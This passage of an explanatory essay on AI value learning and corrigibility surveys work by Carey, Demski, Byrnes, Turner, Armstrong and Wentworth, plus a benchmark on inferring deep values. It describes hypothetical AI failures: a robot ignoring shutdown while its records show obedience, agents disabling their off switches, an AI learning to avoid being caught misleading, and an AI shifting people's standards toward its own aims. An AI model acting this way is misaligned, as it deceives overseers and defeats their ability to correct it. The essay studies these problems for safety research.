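With e = 0.2 and a penalty of 1 point, the threshold falls from 80% to 70%. Most people would accept some loss of deference here, since a household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be almost useless. Freedman and Gleave also point out that many of these failures are mild. A robot that stays on but waits for more information disobeys an order but doesn't carry out the plan people rejected. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

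### What uncertainty can and can't provide

As a system learns from people, its uncertainty shrinks and it eventually has less to gain by asking them, so it defers less. This follows from the threshold even when every assumption is correct. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) finds that, if people are imperfectly rational, a system must represent its uncertainty about their utility function to remain under their supervision. But the file-deletion example and the hotel bookings show that representing uncertainty isn't enough to make a system defer every time.

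Whether the decline does serious harm depends mostly on whether the system is misspecified. The paperclip system has the wrong hypotheses, Carey's robot has the wrong reward formula, and the block-building robot has the wrong model of the person. Making a system more uncertain among the hypotheses it already has would not reliably correct any of these faults. Yudkowsky's critics are therefore right that his example depends on a bad prior. But protection against bad priors was a main reason for wanting corrigibility, and deference based on uncertainty cannot provide that protection once the system is confident in its conclusions.

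This is a reason to make some of a system's deference independent of its beliefs about people's values. Carey proposes a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, inside a system that has no incentive to remove it. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks deference and access to the off switch above the task, so that no amount of task reward can outweigh them.

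*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) changes the goal itself. It starts with an agent that can reject any update to its goal without penalty, and so has no reason to resist updates in other ways. The new goal scores each action by the value the agent would expect if it rejected updates, but doesn't have the agent reject them. The agent should therefore do the task as before and accept changes.

Designers still have to make sure that such a system recognises an instruction to stop. Carey imagines a robot whose software treats two actions as one. The robot predicts people's behaviour perfectly because it can't tell which of the two actions they chose, but it always performs the worse one itself. If the better action was shutting down, the robot could ignore the order forever while its records showed that it had obeyed.

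## Does every set of hypotheses presuppose a specification of values?

Designers have to make many decisions before a system has learned anything, including how it will recognise an order to stop. A common objection to value learning is that these decisions already amount to a specification of values. If so, keeping several hypotheses only hides the specification it was supposed to avoid.

### The objection

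The argument has three premises:

1. Before a system can learn what people want, someone must choose the hypotheses it considers, their prior probabilities, the human model, and the rule that turns the hypotheses into a decision.
2. Each of these choices can change what the system does, even if people give it exactly the same evidence.
3. The system can't correct these choices from the evidence, because it uses them to interpret the evidence.

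So the designers have settled much of what the system will count as good. They gave it several hypotheses because they couldn't write down what people want, but to make these choices well, they would need to know what people want.

The robot with the box of old papers illustrates the second premise. Whether it threw the papers away depended on the prior probability of keepsakes, the scale of the scores, the rule for combining them, and whether keepsakes were on the list. The owner behaved the same way in all these cases.

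Designers also choose what the hypotheses are about. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that there are significant differences between AI that aligns with people's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. If a smoker asks an assistant to buy cigarettes, his instructions and past purchases both favour buying them, but his interests probably don't. A posterior calculated from his purchases could be very accurate about his revealed preferences and still be a poor guide to his interests.

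### Adding another layer of uncertainty

Designers could make the system uncertain about these choices too. But Abram Demski worries in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that uncertainty about values may leave "the same problem one level up", because the designers still have to specify how the system learns.

Suppose they can't decide between the mean and the minimum, so they give the robot both rules, with a probability of 50% each. The robot now needs a rule for combining the two scores, and it is again unsure whether to use the mean or the minimum. Throwing the papers away scores 7 under the mean and −20 under the minimum. The mean of these scores is −6.5, and their minimum is −20. Applying both rules again to −6.5 and −20 gives −13.25 and −20. The gap between the two scores halves each time, so the mean approaches −20.

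The regress converges here, but to the same score as the minimum alone. This would happen even if the robot gave the minimum a probability of only 1% at every level, although it would take more levels. If the designers had listed the mean and the maximum instead, the score would have approached 10. The result depends on which rules the designers list, however many levels of uncertainty they add.

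In *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, Yudkowsky (2017) distinguishes the complexity of human values from the complexity of a rule for learning them. Human values are complicated, but all the information about them is somewhere in people's brains, so a rule that extracts it could be short. He saw no strong reason to think a rule for identifying one limited task had to be very complex, but he wrote in February 2017 that nobody had proposed a satisfactory one, even in principle.

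A rule that relies on signals from people has to allow for those people's mistakes and for the system tampering with the signals. Armstrong and colleagues' remedy for tampering requires designers to choose a default policy in advance, which is another choice of the kind the objection concerns. Yudkowsky points out that having the system learn the rule doesn't avoid these difficulties, because it would learn from the same unreliable signals. It might also learn a rule that works only on a small scale, such as "something good just happened if the humans smiled".

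Demski proposes that systems accept corrections at every level. People could correct an answer, how the system interprets answers, or how it learns to interpret them. People can give explicit feedback at only a few levels, so the system would have to apply what it learns at one level to the others. Otherwise it would remain so uncertain at the higher levels that it could hardly learn at the lower ones.

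This proposal accepts some assumptions but tries to avoid the extra ones that come with a precise numerical goal. Such a goal assumes much more than designers intend, because they mean that good things lie roughly in some direction, while the system treats the goal as exact. How to build such a learner is an open problem. Some of its hypotheses would evaluate other hypotheses, and even themselves, so a single observation could change their probabilities both directly and through these evaluations. Demski wrote in a comment that how all this should work is "quite unclear".

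### Why extending a concept takes a value judgment

The objection also applies to concepts that look purely factual. In *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, Robert Miles discusses a proposal to teach an AI human concepts but not human values. The AI would train on questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" and never on "Should we go ahead with this plan?" People could then ask it for the facts about a plan and judge the plan themselves.

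Miles argues that this would fail for plans that lead to very unfamiliar situations, where people revise their concepts in ways that depend on what they value. An AI that has learned exactly how people use a word today still lacks the information to predict how they will extend it. The post argues for this claim but does not prove it.

Suppose a machine keeps a patient's heart and lungs working after all brain activity has stopped. People who agree on every medical fact can disagree about whether the patient is dead, partly because the answer affects whether doctors should continue treatment. The training questions might include thousands of deaths and still not settle whether this patient is dead.

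Armstrong gives the example of someone deciding that people with severe amnesia lack "true happiness" because they can't form new memories. As a description, this only divides one category into two. But if an AI's goal is to increase true happiness, it could sacrifice these people's happiness to advance any of its goals, so deciding where the term applies also decides whose happiness matters.

Manipulation is an especially awkward case, because a system that learns by asking people questions should avoid it. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a 2026 post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes looks for a definition that separates manipulation from good advice. One proposal is to compare what a person wants after talking to an AI with what they would have wanted if the AI had done nothing. But true information can also change what people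 want, so this test would penalise honest advice.

Another proposal is an AI that provides information without caring what people conclude from it. Byrnes thinks such an AI would be bad at explaining anything new and difficult, since good teachers notice when someone is confused and try again. He suspects that manipulation has no useful value-free definition, because people who call a conversation manipulative instead of helpful are partly expressing the feeling that it was bad.

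### Training for too long or not long enough

An earlier post, Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), describes a related dilemma about training. It considers a hypothetical future AI with two learning algorithms, loosely modelled on the brain. One improves the AI's knowledge of the world, and the other adjusts its desires to fit a reward function more and more closely. For example, a person who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains knowledge without wanting anything new, while a person who tries a new activity and loves it gains a new desire.

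If the algorithm that adjusts desires keeps running, the AI's desires come to fit the mistakes in its reward function too. For example, an AI rewarded for positive feedback might force people to give it by kidnapping their families. Designers could instead stop adjusting the AI's desires once it wants something good, such as "human flourishing". But the AI would keep learning about the world, and its concept of flourishing, a loose bundle of associations, would change as it learned. Eventually it would meet cases that match some of these associations and conflict with others.

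Byrnes compares this with how people handle a hard case, such as whether it would be helpful to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. They think about it from different angles and notice how they feel about each. The AI would have the associations without the feelings. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that it doesn't care about.

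People may overlook this problem because "flourishing" is largely a synonym for "good". When someone asks whether a strange future would count as flourishing, we consult our own moral reactions, so the word's meaning seems to cover new cases correctly without further specification.

Better timing would help only if the AI learned the intended desire before the unwanted ones. Byrnes expects an unwanted desire to come first in some cases. "Don't get caught being misleading" is probably easier to learn than "don't be misleading", because people get annoyed when they catch someone misleading them. An AI that learned the easier rule first would have a bad goal from the start, as the CoinRun agent did.

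He suggests that the human brain avoids part of the dilemma by pausing some updates. People learn compassion from others who are physically present, and they don't unlearn it when those others are absent. For example, he would refuse to press a button that destroyed a planet of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea for his spouse, even if nobody would ever know. Designers who copied this would have to decide which experiences may change the AI's desires.

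An AI that holds several interpretations of "flourishing" still has to extend each of them to new cases. But if the interpretations start to conflict, the AI can recognize that it has reached an unfamiliar case while a person is still available to judge it.

### How much the designers have to know

The first premise applies to every learner. A program that forecasts the weather also needs assumptions, but its programmers can supply them without knowing tomorrow's temperature. The objection therefore succeeds only if a value learner's assumptions must amount to a full account of what people want. The Minecraft assistant is a counterexample for one narrow task. Its designers decided what a building plan looks like and how players' actions relate to it, but didn't have to write any player's plan into the system.

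Evidence can also correct some of the designers' choices, contrary to the third premise. Suppose one designer gives "get the coin" a prior probability of 50% and another gives it 1%. If each of a player's choices multiplies the odds of this hypothesis by about 7.4, as in the earlier CoinRun example, four choices raise the probabilities to 99.97% and 97%, so the difference in priors now matters little.

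Other choices are harder to correct. More evidence doesn't make up for a missing hypothesis or a wrong model of the human. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is not enough to tell people's goals from their mistakes. Watching someone fetch coins doesn't show whether a system should maximise the mean or the minimum.

The objection therefore supports the conclusion that designers have to make some value judgments in advance, but not that they need a full specification. The system may be unable to discover that some of those judgments were wrong. How much this matters depends on how well a system can do when its designers know little.

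### Caution based on random goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tested an agent that used almost no information about what people want beyond its task. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives an agent one main reward function and a set of auxiliary ones. The agent pursues the main reward but pays a penalty for changing its ability to pursue the others:

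penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing).

Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of auxiliary reward i the agent could still earn after taking action a in situation s, and "nothing" means taking no action. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and an agent that does nothing could earn 10 points of one and 6 of the other. If it pushes a crate into a corner, it could earn only 7 and 5. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4, and dividing by 10 + 6 = 16 gives 0.25. With λ at 0.67, as in most of the experiments, the agent loses about 0.17 points for pushing the crate.

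Each auxiliary reward assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every possible state of a small grid world. The researchers usually used 30 of these rewards and did not assume that the set included the correct reward function. In each of five worlds, the agent earned 1 point for completing its task, and the researchers subtracted 2 points from its final score if it caused a particular side effect. The agent never observed this deduction.

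| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Agent with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed |
| Disabling its own off switch | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Passed | Passed |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed |

A simpler version of the agent, which learned by trial and error instead of planning ahead, failed only the off-switch test and needed only five random rewards. Turner and colleagues explain that abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. A broken machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one people have in mind, so an agent can protect that goal without knowing what it is.

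This is good evidence against the strong form of the objection, because random numbers don't specify human values. But the results depended on the designers' choices. When the penalty compared each outcome with the world's starting state, the agent blocked the pallet, because the pallet's movement counted as a change. When the penalty compared outcomes with a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. When the penalty counted only losses of ability, the agent disabled its off switch, because staying on increased its abilities and the penalty ignored gains.

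The strength of the penalty is a choice too. Reaching the goal ended the task, so the agent could no longer earn any of the auxiliary rewards. The penalty for finishing was therefore λ, and the adjusted reward was 1 − λ. If λ was above 1, the agent never finished.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) also tests the method in complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The method avoided side effects there without doing worse at the intended task. The thesis proves that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids shutdown. A random reward function can therefore be useful when the agent only preserves its ability to pursue it, even though maximising that function can be dangerous.

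The penalty protects the agent's abilities, which are not always what people care about. A household robot that read its owner's diary aloud to a visitor would hardly change its own abilities, but the owner might be furious. Byrnes's 2026 post also concludes that the method doesn't help distinguish advice from manipulation. Preserving other goals can make mistakes in the main reward less harmful, but someone still has to supply that reward.

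### Handling one breakdown at a time

Armstrong accepts that people's concepts break down in unfamiliar situations, but denies that designers need an ideal theory that covers every possible world. A robot that sorts objects in a factory only needs to handle the ambiguous objects that reach it. He thinks people develop their morality in this way, starting with strong intuitions about loosely defined things and adjusting them when the definitions stop working.

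The system first has to detect a breakdown. Armstrong proposes measuring it by taking the weighted average of the best scores the system could get by pursuing each candidate reward alone, then subtracting the best score it could get on the weighted average of the rewards. Suppose the CoinRun agent gives equal weight to "get the coin" and "go right", each worth 10 points. When the coin is at the right-hand end, one run satisfies both goals, so the measure is 10 − 10 = 0. If the agent has time to satisfy only one goal, its best combined score is 5 and the measure is 10 − 5 = 5. The agent should then ask for guidance or act cautiously.

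People can often extend the concept by considering why they cared about it. If smiles and inner feelings no longer went together, most people would say the feeling was what mattered. People also have preferences about their preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences. They may want their values to be consistent, simple, similar to their other values, or respectful of individuals. A system could learn these meta-preferences from the people it serves and use them when a concept no longer clearly applies. If the meta-preferences support several ways of extending the concept, Armstrong would have the system keep a cautious mixture of those extensions.

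A broader concept can sometimes resolve a conflict between goals. He imagines an AI police officer that also does social work, and has learned to make people happy and to enforce the law. When these goals first conflict, the AI may infer that its programmers approved of both and use their approval as a guide. But approval is also a proxy, so relying on it could bring back the problem of a system that learns to please its grader.

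Meta-preferences reduce the need to specify values fully in advance, because people can add a little more information each time a concept fails. Value judgments are still necessary, though. For example, someone who cares most about consistency might extend the concept of "happiness" to people with amnesia differently from someone who cares most about caution.

Armstrong also expects this process to reach a limit. A powerful enough AI could get any answer it wanted by choosing which question to ask, even if every question met its standards for honesty. People would then have nothing left to teach it, and it would have to use its own judgment to extend their values. The result would depend on what it had learned by then.

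### Finding a concept the model already has

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth hopes that future AI systems will learn human values without anyone specifying them. Neural networks trained to predict the world often develop a simple internal representation of trees, although nobody defines a tree for them. Wentworth explains this by describing "tree" as a natural abstraction, a summary of the information that matters far away from the tree. The exact positions of the molecules in the trunk have no noticeable effect on distant things, so a network with limited capacity can ignore them.

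Wentworth thought there was about a 70% chance that many systems trained for prediction would develop a simple representation of human values. If they do, designers only have to direct the system to that representation, though this is still hard. A perfect physical simulation of some people would contain their values, but a programmer would have no obvious way to find them among the simulated molecules.

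Wentworth suggests that human feedback might be enough to direct the system if the feedback is informative enough for the system to predict people's judgments by using its own concept of their values. The feedback must also be noisy enough that the system doesn't discover it could predict the judgments even better by modelling how people make them, including their mistakes. He acknowledges that feedback of this quality may not exist. He put the chance that the whole plan would work at about 10% in the short term.

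*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests part of this hope by checking whether a model chooses the deeper of two explanations for what someone prefers. In one example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and these doctors all happen to work in family medicine. An assistant that has understood the patient would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that has learned the coincidence would recommend only family doctors.

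Each test showed a language model 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user. In all of these choices, a deep value such as avoiding harm went together with a shallow preference such as formal language. The model then had to predict a choice in which the two conflicted, for example between a harmless option in informal language and a less careful one in formal language. The deep values were moral duties and social values from earlier work in philosophy and psychology. People helped select the shallow preferences.

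Nine models followed the deep value in 30% of almost 105,000 trials, and each did significantly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 40%. More examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the deep value raised the average to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

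On average, two models gave the same answer 74% of the time. If each independently followed the deep value 30% of the time, they would agree about 58% of the time. The models in an ensemble would therefore often make the same shallow guess, with little disagreement to reveal it.

The models mostly failed to infer a user's preferred value from the user's choices, but they were good at picking the matching option when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them the value. The failure therefore doesn't show that they lacked the concepts. This fits Wentworth's view that directing a system to the right concept is harder than getting it to learn the concept. The result also suggests that a few examples won't reliably direct a system to the right concept if a simpler explanation fits them just as well.

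The test is deliberately a worst case, since both explanations fitted every example perfectly. People also sometimes do care about style, so a prediction based on the shallow preference isn't always unreasonable. In the studies that checked the materials, people knew which values the options or the user represented, so we can't tell how often they would infer the deep value from the same examples. Wentworth's plan would require training the models on the examples, but here the models only read them. All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier.

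A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 post is more hopeful about language models. Models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions absorbed from human writing and later training. The commenter thinks that much of morality comes from culture rather than instinct. For most of history, few people objected to slavery, even when they saw its victims every day. Later generations learned to care through argument and example, and an AI could learn from the same arguments.

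Byrnes replied that he might have been thinking about part of the problem wrongly, and that today's language models are "basically fine", mainly because they imitate people. He expects later systems to depend more on reinforcement learning, which would weaken the influence of imitation. He also doubts that good answers about science fiction are a real test, since the internet is full of stories about strange futures and people's reactions to them.

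In his 2026 post, he considers having an AI learn which interactions people regard as good, without defining manipulation or any similar concept. This would require much less specification in advance. But an AI that also has its own aims for the world might gradually change people's standards until they approved of what it wanted to do.
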